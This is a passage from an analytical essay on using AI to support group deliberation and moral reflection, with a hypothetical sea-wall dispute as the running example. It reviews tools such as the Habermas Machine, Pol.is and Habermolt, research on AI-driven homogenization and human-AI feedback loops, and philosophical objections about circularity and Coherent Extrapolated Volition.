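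The design also relies on people being sincere. A resident who learned how the system worked might misstate her opinion to pull the statement towards her side. She would be more tempted to do this in a real dispute about the wall than in an experiment, and nobody knows whether people would still take part in good faith or trust the result.

The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts either. If all five residents believed that the wall would cost twice as much as the engineers estimate, their common statement would probably be based on the same mistake. The researchers deliberately didn't address the quality of people's information, but they suggest that another AI could help people learn about the issue before they write.

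### Agreement without an exchange of reasons

The main criticism is that agreeing to a statement is different from reasoning together. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine reduces people to producing and evaluating opinions. Participants write twice and rank statements twice, always in private, so they never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it. He argues that deliberation should help people work out what they ought to want, whereas the system takes their preferences as given and looks for the text that best satisfies them.

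Palomo Hernández also thinks the designers misread Habermas. In Habermas's view, people who argue in good faith must be open to agreement, but a discussion that ends in disagreement has not failed. The Habermas Machine always produces a winning statement, even when the residents' positions are irreconcilable. An article in Communications of the ACM adds that the system removes friction that may help people understand each other's values.

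The best reply is that the statement is only a proposal. Tessler and colleagues (2026) say the system isn't meant to produce binding policies, and that people can criticise, revise or reject what it writes. The system could also state what a group disagrees about, which would give members an agenda for their next discussion. Writing in private may make people more honest, because nobody can judge them.

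This largely answers the objection about forced agreement, as long as a city reports how many people endorsed the statement and not only that it won. It is less convincing on whether people reason together. A resident who criticises a draft has to think about a position that isn't hers, but nobody replies to her critique, so she sees how the text changed without learning why her neighbour disagrees. If the statement is used to start a conversation, she can still find out. Palomo Hernández acknowledges that he studied the published design and not the system in use, so he can't show how much people reflected while they wrote.

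### Mapping disagreement with Pol.is

Pol.is maps a group's opinions instead of writing a common position. People post short statements and vote on one another's, and the software groups people who vote alike and shows where the groups agree and disagree. In the sea-wall dispute, one group might want the wall and another the hospital, but the map could show that both want to keep the land by the harbour free of new buildings.

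This works with far more people than the Habermas Machine has handled so far, and a minority that votes together can appear as its own group instead of being lost in a summary. But Tessler and colleagues point out that the software works mainly from votes and can do little with people's reasons. Two residents may both reject the wall, one because she discounts the future and the other because she doubts the engineers' forecast. If the posted statements don't bring out that difference, the map will place the two residents together.

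### Bringing in missing perspectives

*Consensus or Diversity?*, a small Dutch study by Xia, Wang and colleagues from 2026, compared an AI that looks for common ground with one that adds disagreement. Sixteen master's students discussed two climate policies by text chat in groups of four. One policy would make homeowners improve their buildings' energy performance, and the other would expand offshore wind power. Each group had one discussion with each AI.

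Every two and a half minutes, the chat paused for a message from the AI. The consensus-seeking AI summarised the discussion and suggested a compromise. The other AI compared the discussion with profiles based on a survey of more than 12,000 Dutch people and picked a kind of person whose view was missing. It introduced that person to the group and raised an objection from their perspective, with supporting evidence.

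With the consensus-seeking AI, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. With the other AI, most groups became more moderate. Students also thought the second AI helped them more to understand different opinions, but it didn't increase their respect or empathy for people who held them. The study had only four groups and didn't formally test whether the changes in opinion were statistically significant, so these results could easily be due to chance, and Xia and colleagues call them descriptive.

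The study nevertheless shows how much the findings depend on the measure. If three of a group's four members opposed wind farms and the fourth came to agree with them, Tessler and colleagues' measure would record less division, while Xia and colleagues' would record polarization. Neither measure shows whether the fourth person heard a good argument or just gave in.

### AI representatives on Habermolt

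Habermolt takes the most work away from people. On this public website, described in *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), each user has an AI agent that deliberates for them. The agent interviews the user and keeps notes on their views. It can then join discussions by itself, write an opinion in the user's name, rank the candidate statements and propose new ones. The site uses the Schulze method to choose the winning statement, and users can correct what their agents have written at any time.

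The agents' opinions were probably more alike than their users' views. Within discussions, opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users had an average similarity score of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions based on an interview about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents opened with the same words. The size of the gap is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and the users who chose each method may have differed. But agents with longer notes about their users didn't write more distinctive opinions, which suggests that the language model was supplying much of the content.

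Users rarely corrected their agents. Of the 91 people whose agents on the site had submitted an opinion, only 8 revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked, even though the site sends a weekly email asking them to review something their agent did.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a common statement, using language models as judges. The site's own method gave the statements that best represented the agents' opinions, but they were vague. Asking a single model to be specific gave the most practical statements. The same trade-off could affect the Habermas Machine, since a statement like "the city should care about future residents" will attract more support than one that sets a budget and a completion date.

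### How much judgement people exercise

The designs leave people very different amounts of thinking to do:

| Design | What people do | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch study | Argue with each other and answer objections | Finds missing perspectives |
| Habermas Machine | Write an opinion, criticise a draft, rank statements | Writes the common position |
| Pol.is | Post short statements and vote | Groups the voters |
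| Habermolt, without a topic interview | Give an earlier interview, correct the agent if they wish | Writes opinions and ranks statements |

The Dutch design gives people the most practice at judgement, because they must respond to each other and to a view that nobody in the room holds. They get less practice at noticing what is missing, since the AI does that for them. With the Habermas Machine, people practise finding fault with a well-written AI proposal, a skill close to the one they would need to judge AI advice on a postponed value choice. On Pol.is, people make many quick judgements without giving reasons, but they have to work out a compromise themselves.

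None of these studies tested whether people reasoned better afterwards without the tool. Low and colleagues ask whether Habermolt changes the people it represents at all, because the agents do most of the deliberating while their users are away. A resident who had not thought about the sea wall could learn from an email that she had helped settle her city's position on it.

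## Can individuals think better while people think more alike?

On Habermolt, AI agents often wrote very similar opinions for different users. People who do their own thinking with AI could also come to think more alike, because many of them get suggestions from the same few models. This homogenization, a fall in the variety of ideas or views across a population, can happen even when each person's work improves. Several writing experiments have found it, though the effect is usually small and seems to depend on whether the ideas come from the AI or from the person.

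### How a group can do worse when its members do better

Suppose 100 residents each estimate what the sea wall will cost, and the city takes the average. Some guess too high and others too low, so many of their errors cancel out. Now suppose they all ask a chatbot that underestimates the price of concrete. Each estimate may be closer to the truth than before, but most will be too low, and averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares.

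A formula shows how these effects combine. Let v be the variance of each person's error (the average squared error, if people don't err in one direction overall), r the correlation between any two people's errors, and n the number of people. If r is 0, one person's error tells us nothing about anyone else's, and if r is 1, everyone makes the same error. Then:

error variance of the group's average = v × (r + (1 − r)/n)

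As the group grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero, but r stays where it is. For example, suppose that v is 1 and r is 0 without AI, and that AI cuts v to 0.6 but raises r to 0.2. These numbers are only illustrative:

| Group size | Error variance without AI | Error variance with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.125 |

One resident is more accurate with AI, and so is a household of three. But for 100 residents, the error variance is about twelve times as high with AI as without it. Together, 100 residents using AI are only about as accurate as eight working without it.

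The example overstates the residents' independence, though, because people who read the same newspaper already share some errors. If r were 0.3 without AI, the error variance for 100 people would be about 0.31. An AI that cut v to 0.6 and raised r to 0.4 would lower that variance to about 0.24, so the group would become more accurate too. Whether AI makes a group less accurate therefore depends partly on how independent its members were before they used it.

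Shared errors can also decide a vote. Students in Puppart and Aru's control group accepted more than half of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. If a large group received the same wrong recommendation and accepted it at that rate, the majority would vote for the wrong answer even if everyone else found the right one.

### Stories and metaphors

Most experiments on homogenization measure how similar people's texts are rather than how correlated their errors are. In an early experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*) had 293 people write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people, who didn't know which writers had access to AI, rated the stories.

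Access to five AI ideas raised ratings of novelty by 8.1% and of usefulness (for example, how suitable the story was for its readers) by 9.0%. Writers who scored lowest on a word test of creativity beforehand gained the most, and those who scored highest gained almost nothing. But the stories of writers with access to AI were also more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of its group rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with five. The change is small, but scores in the group without AI spanned only 8.1 points. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using AI while readers get a narrower range of stories.

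*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that AI improved individual work and reduced effort, but collective variety declined as more of the population adopted the same AI agent.

Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, tested whether it matters what the AI contributes. Their study is a preprint that has not yet gone through peer review. They had 644 people write metaphors about experiences such as a boring class, in the form "It feels like ___. This is because ___." Some wrote without AI. Others saw five complete suggestions from GPT-4o first. A third group wrote their own metaphor, then saw five suggestions for the explanation. The researchers compared each metaphor with the average of the others on the same topic, so a higher score means less variety:

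| | Native English speakers | Other speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggests metaphors and explanations | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI suggests explanations only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

When AI suggested the metaphors, people's metaphors became more alike, and the extra variety from non-native speakers became too small to detect. Neither happened when people came up with their own metaphors.

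That is encouraging for tools that leave the ideas to the user, but less so for reflection on values. When Dong and Yakura compared the metaphors together with their explanations, responses from people who had received help only with explanations were also more alike than responses from people without AI. The researchers interpret this as a convergence of style. But the AI had suggested what came after "because", which is where people give their reasons in an argument about values. A resident who decides for herself about the wall and then asks a chatbot why she is right might end up with the same reasons as everyone else who asked.

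### Similar answers from different models

Using different models would help people avoid thinking alike only if the models gave different answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They scored the similarity of the answers on a scale where answers to unrelated requests score about 0.1 to 0.2. For 79% of the requests, a single model's answers averaged above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

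These numbers exaggerate how often the models had the same idea. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the answers and found that pairs expressing different ideas still typically scored about 0.7 for similarity, because they answered the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. But pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so answering the same request doesn't explain all of their similarity.

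It is also unclear how varied people's answers would have been. In a further test, Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and about 80% of the answers compared it to a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, so the models may just have been repeating what people often say. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

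Dong and Yakura do provide a human comparison. To discourage hidden AI use, they ended the session of anyone who repeatedly switched browser tabs. They also had three models complete the same tasks while playing the participants, matched on age, language, education and politics. Every set of AI metaphors was less varied than every human set. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most varied model, reached about 75% of the variety of people working without AI. So organisers who use AI characters to stand in for residents missing from a discussion would probably hear a narrower range of views than those residents hold.

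Newer models may reduce the problem. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared AI and human ideas for products that college students might buy. The AI ideas were seven times as likely as the human ones to rank in the top 10%. Newer models produced more varied ideas than older ones, but still less varied than people's.

### Narrower topics in science

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million natural science papers published between 1980 and 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But the papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that researchers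 worked on the same problem without building on each other's results.

These findings don't show that AI caused scientists to narrow their interests. AI works best where data are plentiful, and Hao and colleagues found that such fields had adopted it most. Scientists in those fields might have studied the same topics anyway. Papers that used AI made up only 0.75% of the total, and most of the period studied came before large language models. The papers citing a given AI paper also covered a 3.46% wider range of topics than those citing a non-AI paper, so AI research doesn't seem to lead to narrower follow-up work. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) calls the broader evidence mixed, with AI both helping and limiting scientists' creativity.

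If data draw attention to certain questions, something similar could happen when people reflect on values. An AI could easily find figures on flood deaths and building costs, but hardly any on what residents owe to people who haven't been born. Residents who use it to prepare might spend most of their time on the questions that have figures.

### Essays and opinions

Similar answers from models matter here only if people adopt them. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that most of the studies it reviews compare text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) instead looked at what people wrote with help from LLMs. The 247 participants each wrote a short creative essay and a short argumentative one. One argumentative question was what students should learn at school,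 which is partly a question of value.

Some participants wrote without AI, and others had one AI assistant that commented on their draft. Essays written with the assistant scored a third of a point higher on a five-point scale. They also contained slightly more similar ideas, with an average similarity of 0.748 compared with 0.735 without AI (p = 0.033). So even short comments on people's own writing may push them towards the same ideas. But the difference is small, and a language model both scored the essays and picked out the ideas to compare.

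There is less sign that people's opinions converge. In *DeliberationBench*, ratings of political proposals spread slightly further apart after people discussed them with a chatbot. But people's reasons could become more alike even as their ratings diverge. One resident might rate the wall 2 out of 10 and another 9, yet both could have picked their reasons from the same six arguments. To detect this, researchers would need to compare reasons as well as ratings.

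### Different errors and different values

Variety helps the city estimate the cost of the wall only because residents make different mistakes. If everyone knew the right figure, losing that variety would not make the estimate worse.

Differences in values are harder to assess. If half the residents would discount future lives at 3% a year and the other half not at all, a rate of 1.5% would be a compromise. It can be closer to the truth only if there is a correct rate, and philosophers disagree about whether there is. If there is, the formula applies to moral errors too. An error that everyone shares would be especially dangerous, because a society may notice a moral error only when someone disagrees.

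Even if there is no correct rate, variety may matter for legitimacy. A resident who loses the vote on the wall has more reason to accept the result if people with her view had a fair chance to develop and argue for it. They don't have that chance if the chatbot everyone uses never mentions their main reason. Even if everyone voted freely, the vote could leave out a view that many people would have held if they had heard it.

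Variety also keeps options open, which is the point of deferral. Later generations may come to agree with a view that few people hold today, and they will find it easier to take seriously if someone is still defending it. Language models could help preserve such views, because a user can ask for the best case for almost any position, but only if she knows the position exists. The loss of variety could also get worse if developers train later models on increasingly similar human writing.

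Less variety can also be a sign of progress. Moral opinion narrowed when people stopped defending slavery, and few would want that variety back. Agreement is worrying when people would have reached different conclusions with a different tool.

### Thinking before asking

The simplest remedy is for people to think before they consult AI. Dong and Yakura cite earlier research, including a 2025 study by Qin and colleagues, in which people kept more of their original ideas if they came up with some before using a language model. Dong and Yakura's own results are consistent with this. A tool for residents could ask them to write down their main considerations about the wall before it suggests any.

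Students in Fischer and colleagues' trial learned less when they had to read before using an AI tutor, and people might also learn less if they had to wait to use AI. That trial taught material with right answers, so a tool could answer residents' factual questions immediately but hold back its arguments until they had written their own.

The language people use with the AI may also make a difference. Dong and Yakura let non-native English speakers choose, and 37% chose their own language. Their metaphors were slightly more varied than those of non-native speakers who used English, even after translation. But the gap was small, and people who prefer their own language may differ in other ways.

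### Several assistants and varied prompts

In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, another group used two assistants, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, with different roles. For the argumentative essay, one raised counterarguments while the other checked logic and evidence. The average similarity of ideas in this group's essays was 0.737, almost the same as without AI. The essays were about as good as those written with one assistant.

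This is promising but uncertain, since the difference between one assistant and two was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). The researchers also changed the number of models and their roles together, so we can't tell which helped. The roles may matter more, because among people with one assistant, some had Claude and others had ChatGPT, yet their ideas still became more alike than those of people without AI. Spreading residents across two companies' products might therefore do little to keep their ideas varied. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* also found that more varied agents helped preserve variety, as did letting people work with the AI in smaller steps.

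In a separate mathematics experiment, Kumar and colleagues tested whether several assistants help people learn. Students with a tutor got 59% of questions right on a later test without AI. Those who also had two AI "classmates" that made deliberate mistakes got 65%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Developers could also ask a single model for less obvious answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with metaphors, for example by telling models to work out what most language models would write and then write something different. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the number of different ideas did not clearly rise, and many more answers were too unclear to classify. Generating far more answers may work better. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, the range of AI product ideas approached the human range as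 the number of ideas grew. A resident won't read hundreds of arguments about the wall, but an assembly's organisers could sort through them when preparing its briefing.

### Deliberately biased assistants

A less obvious remedy is to give people biased assistants. According to Stanford SCALE, Shiyang Lai and colleagues reported in September 2026 that people using biased AI did as well as or better than people using default or neutral AI on fact-checking, investment and graduate-level coding tasks.

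An AI assistant's bias could help a person by offsetting their own. A resident who tends to overestimate costs might get closer to the truth with an assistant that underestimates them. Bias might also make people check the AI's work more carefully. The effect on a group would depend largely on whether the assistants shared the same bias. If they did, people's errors would become more correlated, but if the assistants were biased in different directions, some of those errors would cancel out.

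That reasoning works for costs, where there is a correct figure, but it is risky for values. A city could give half its residents an assistant that favours the wall and the other half one that opposes it. Opinion across the city might stay balanced, but each resident's view would depend partly on which assistant she happened to get. This arrangement would fail the reversal test for persuasion. It would be fairer to give everyone both assistants and tell them which side each is on, as with opposing lawyers in court.

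### Who would choose variety

People may not choose these remedies. Biased AI reduces perceived helpfulness, according to the title of Lai and colleagues' paper. In Kumar and colleagues' writing experiment, people found one assistant more helpful than two, and those with two more often felt overwhelmed or confused. In an experiment listed by Stanford SCALE, people with contrarian AI teammates were less satisfied with their teamwork than people in all-human groups.

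A company that competes for users therefore has little reason to offer such tools by default, and a user who wants a better essay has little reason to look for them. A city can ask residents to write down their views before an assembly begins, but it can't ask the same of everyone at home who uses a chatbot to think about the wall.

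## Is it circular to use AI to improve the values AI should serve?

If most people reflect with the same few AI systems, those systems help to form the values that later systems are supposed to serve. Critics see a circle in this:

1. Advanced AI should serve the values people hold after reflection.
2. People will reflect with the help of AI.
3. Developers built that AI according to some earlier view of good values and good reflection.
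4. So the values AI ends up serving depend partly on that earlier view, which nobody has checked independently.

Developers almost certainly start from some view, since even if their tool only asks questions, they have to decide which questions are worth asking. But calling the process circular could mean that AI influences people's values, that people would be relying on AI to justify their trust in AI, or that whoever builds the tool controls the result.

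### Influence, justification and control

The fact that AI influences people's values is a weak objection on its own, because parents, schools and novels do too. A resident who learned from her grandmother to care about future generations can still ask whether her grandmother was right. The important question is whether she could find out if the influence had misled her.

Justification is a harder problem. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) examines arguments that defend a source of belief using premises from that same source. Suppose someone wants to show that people's senses are reliable. She collects cases in which a person believed there was a goldfinch outside the window, and checks each one by looking. She has no reason to accept her premises unless she already trusts her eyes, even though the argument isn't logically circular, since its conclusion isn't one of its premises. Asking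 a friend to look doesn't help, because he has to use his eyes too. A resident is in the same position if she asks a chatbot whether its advice about the sea wall was fair, then asks a second copy of the same model.

Alston thinks such arguments still have some value. If people's senses are reliable, and people can have justified beliefs about goldfinches without first proving that reliability, the argument can give them a good reason to trust their senses. But it can't persuade anyone who doubts the senses, because she would also doubt the premises. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, a reply to Alston, argues that his tolerant view has more serious drawbacks than he thought.

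One problem is that bad sources can pass the same test. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes a later example of Alston's, in which a crystal ball would also turn out to be reliable if people used it to check its record. A chatbot with bad values might rate its past advice as highly as one with good values would. The encyclopedia also discusses the view that once people have a specific reason to distrust a source, they can't restore their trust by consulting it again. If the resident learns that the chatbot's developer trained it to favour construction firms, the chatbot's assurances can't remove her doubt.

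In one respect, AI is easier to check than eyesight. Alston calls a source "basic" if every good argument for its reliability has to draw on that source, and he thinks perception, memory and reasoning are probably basic. AI is more like a fuel gauge, which a driver can check by measuring the fuel. People can check a chatbot's advice against books, their neighbours' views and their own judgement, but only while these remain independent of AI. If AI has shaped all three, it has in practice become a basic source for the person relying on it.

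The objection about control concerns power, so it would remain even if everyone reasoned well. A developer that decides what its tool treats as a good reason, and how the tool changes from year to year, has more influence over a city's values than any resident does. The city could insist on seeing the tool's instructions, give residents a say in how it is designed, or make it easy to switch to another tool. These measures would spread control more widely, but they wouldn't guarantee better values.

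### Starting from inherited views

Defenders of AI-aided reflection can reply that all reflection starts from views and tools that people inherited. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls described a way to improve on inherited views. A person starts with the moral judgements she is most confident about and looks for principles that fit them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises whichever seems less credible, and she continues until her judgements and principles fit together. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

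For example, a resident might start with a discount rate of 3%, then realise how little weight it gives to deaths a century from now. She finds this unacceptable, so she lowers the rate to zero. She then notices that a zero rate might require the living to give up nearly everything, because so many people are still to be born. She finds this unacceptable too, so she keeps the rate at zero but limits how much the living owe. She has corrected her first view using only other beliefs she already held.

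On this account, an AI tool doesn't have to be free of bias, any more than a person's upbringing does. Societies whose traditions accepted slavery eventually rejected it, partly by appealing to other parts of those traditions.

The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that making prejudices consistent with each other doesn't make them credible. Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method further, proposed that people also test their principles against broader theories, such as those about what a person is or how societies work. He wanted those theories to have some support apart from the moral judgements the principles were designed to fit. Otherwise the theories might only repeat the same judgements in another form.

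AI-aided reflection needs the same kind of independence. If a chatbot supplies the resident's principle, the cases she tests it on and the theory that explains both, all three may fit together without her having independently tested any of them.

### A model of mutual adjustment

A simple model shows why agreement between people and AI isn't evidence that they are right. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose people and an AI each give some weight to the interests of people alive a century from now, where 0 means no weight and 1 means as much weight as the interests of people alive today. People start at 0 and the AI at 1. In each round, people move a tenth of the way towards the AI's view. At the same time, the developer retrains the AI on what people say, which moves it four tenths of the way towards theirs.

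| Round | People | AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.30 | 0.125 |
| Eventually | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

The gap halves in each round. People move up by 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.025 and so on, which adds up to 0.2. The AI moves down four times as far and meets them there. If p is the share of the gap that people close in each round and a is the share that the AI closes, then:

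final weight = people's start + (AI's start − people's start) × p/(p + a)

The formula doesn't include the correct weight, so people and AI would settle at 0.2 whether the correct weight was 0, 0.7 or 1, and even if there was no correct weight. If people moved four tenths of the way and the AI a tenth, they would settle at 0.8. If the developer stopped retraining the AI, people would end up at 1, where the AI started. Their agreement therefore shows only that they have adjusted to each other.

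Suppose people also have a check that the AI didn't shape, such as their own experience or arguments they have worked through without it. In each round, this check moves them a further tenth of the way from their current view towards 0.7. Both people and AI eventually settle at 0.7, wherever they started. But after four rounds they nearly agree, with people at about 0.37 and the AI at about 0.35. If they took this agreement to mean they had finished reflecting, they would stop about halfway. The check also has to be good, because one that pulled people towards 0.1 would bring both people and AI to 0.1.

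### Evidence of feedback loops

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which even a good check can fail. Each person repeatedly makes her own imperfect measurement of some quantity, such as the cost of the wall. People tell an AI their beliefs, and the AI combines them and reports the result. People treat this report as independent evidence, although it contains their own beliefs, so they count some evidence twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence, and the cycle repeats.

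Whether the loop does harm depends on how much people and the AI trust each other. Let λ₁ be the trust the AI gives each person and λ₂ the trust each person gives the AI, where 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Everyone's beliefs converge on the truth if the number of people times λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, but above 1 everyone becomes increasingly confident in a false answer. With 100 people and one AI, this happens even when both trust levels are just above 0.1.

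In the simpler model, the outside check wins because people give it the same attention in every round. In Qiu and colleagues' model, confidence from double counting grows exponentially while evidence from measurements accumulates at a steady rate, so new measurements soon have almost no effect. Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust a source less when it represents a larger group, which would weaken the loop. Their model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than people.

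They then simulated a loop with 100 agents running on GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents consulted an "authority" that they believed was an expert, though it got its beliefs from them. They discussed four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, and on each one they converged near one end of the range of opinion. But the agents were language models instructed to trust the authority, and they received no new evidence, so people's views might be harder to change.

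The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations people had with OpenAI's models over a year, and measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in what users wrote. This variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three of the model updates they could test. Among the most active 1% of users, variety fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

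Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why variety fell. A new model might change what people write about even if it has learned nothing from them, so the data don't show that people and models influence each other.

Experiments give clearer evidence that AI can amplify people's biases. In *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied 1,401 people and found that interacting with AI amplified their biases more than interacting with other people did. This was partly because AI systems exaggerated biases and partly because of how people perceived AI. They also found that participants often didn't realise how much the AI had influenced them.

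According to The Debrief, people were less likely to be influenced by the AI's answers when the researchers told them that the answers came from another person. It also reports that accurate AI improved people's judgements, so a loop can spread corrections as well as mistakes. But developers need right answers to measure accuracy, and they have none for how much weight people should give future generations.

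### Checks from outside the loop

A check can break the circle only if it can disagree with the AI for reasons the AI didn't supply. The easiest check to arrange is a second opinion from another company's model. It may catch a bias that one developer introduced, but Jiang and colleagues found similar answers across models, which suggests that the second model may depend on the same source as the first. Agreement between models is therefore only weak reassurance, though disagreement is still a good reason to look more closely.

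Groups that deliberate without AI provide a more independent check. A city could ask some residents to discuss the wall using printed briefings and human moderators, then compare their conclusions and reasons with those of residents who used AI. A difference would show where to look for a mistake, though not which group was right. This check will weaken as fewer people form their views without AI and more authors use it to write briefings. Researchers could record unaided views now for later comparison. The older views wouldn't deserve special authority, since a similar record from 1750 would have included many defences of slavery.

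People can also check some arguments themselves. If a chatbot tells the resident that she discounts the future for sea walls but not for pensions, she can confirm the inconsistency, whoever built the chatbot. But most moral arguments depend on a judgement that something is acceptable or unacceptable, and years of talking to AI may have shaped that judgement. People also miss errors they could have caught, as the Estonian students did when they accepted ChatGPT's wrong answers to puzzles.

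Reversible decisions leave time for other checks to work, though they can't show whether a view is right. The city could build a low wall on foundations strong enough for a higher one, then review the decision in twenty years. But a flood before then could do damage that a higher wall would have prevented. The review could also be a formality if everyone taking part had learned about the issue from the same AI.

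The circularity objection is therefore strong if a society has let all its independent checks lapse, but much weaker if some remain. Answering the objection about control as well would require someone other than the AI's developer to choose the checks.

### Predicting what people would value

AI might instead predict what people would value after ideal reflection. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed building an AI to do this. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense, Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky extends this idea to humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wished to be, and would look for wishes they agreed on. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he stresses that the builders would not directly impose their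 personal values.

Yudkowsky's proposal is quite different from AI-aided reflection, because people wouldn't have to do any reflecting themselves, but it doesn't avoid the circle either. He wants the AI to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would wish it to, but it needs some method before it can find out what that way is. "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum," he writes. The programmers have to supply a first method, which the process can later replace, and he allows that different first methods might lead to different final ones.

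Yudkowsky also wants the AI to replace itself with something people preferred, or shut down, if their extrapolated wishes opposed the whole project. But the AI would use its own method to determine whether they opposed it, so a serious flaw in the method could hide the objection. A later description, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, limits the proposal to developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated goals.

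The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that people have a single set of ideal values for an AI to find. If a person's real values are whatever she would hold after an ideal process, someone has to decide which process is ideal. Giving her all the relevant information would not be enough, because even if she knew every fact about floods and future people, she would still have to decide how much those people matter. She could use the process she now favours, but she may be torn between several or mistaken about which to trust. Using the process she would favour after an ideal process would be circular, because she would already need to know which process is ideal.

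Carlsmith points out that a bad process can easily win the approval of the people it changes. If someone brainwashed a man into caring only about paperclips, he might later believe the brainwashing had shown him what matters. So when residents who have reflected with AI for years say it made them wiser, their testimony is weak evidence, because they might say the same if it had misled them.

Carlsmith still thinks people can learn from their idealized selves. Different processes of reflection might agree on a lot, and hardly any of them would lead someone to devote her life to eating bricks. He suggests treating the results as advice that a person can accept or reject. An AI could show a resident where several lines of reflection might lead, but she would still have to choose between them.

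### Is reflection one procedure?

Some sceptics doubt that people who favour reflection all mean the same thing by it. It is fairly clear how to compare two outcomes in detail, but much less clear how someone should reflect on whether happiness matters at all, or when she would be finished.

Lukas Gloor has tried to describe a good setting for moral reflection, and finds that doing so requires many judgement calls. A person who reflects alone for years may become lonely, but if she has company, she may adopt her friends' values. The order in which she meets the arguments may affect her conclusions. Even an AI adviser designed to be neutral needs some method of doing philosophy.

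Wei Dai is concerned that people don't understand philosophical reasoning well enough to tell whether an AI is doing it properly. He also points out that human debate is closely tied to competition for resources. Gloor thinks people might reflect more carefully without that competition, but might also adopt values they couldn't live by in ordinary life. A long reflection in a rich and peaceful future could therefore reach different conclusions from one held today, even if people reasoned equally well in both.

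If the result depends on the procedure, choosing the procedure is a value choice. People can't defer that choice, because they need some procedure before they can begin reflecting. A city could let residents reflect in several ways, such as reading alone, meeting in assemblies and using different AI tools, and act first on conclusions that the groups reached independently. But if the assemblies gave future people nearly full weight and the chatbot users gave them one-fifth weight, residents would have to decide which procedure to trust before they could decide about the wall.
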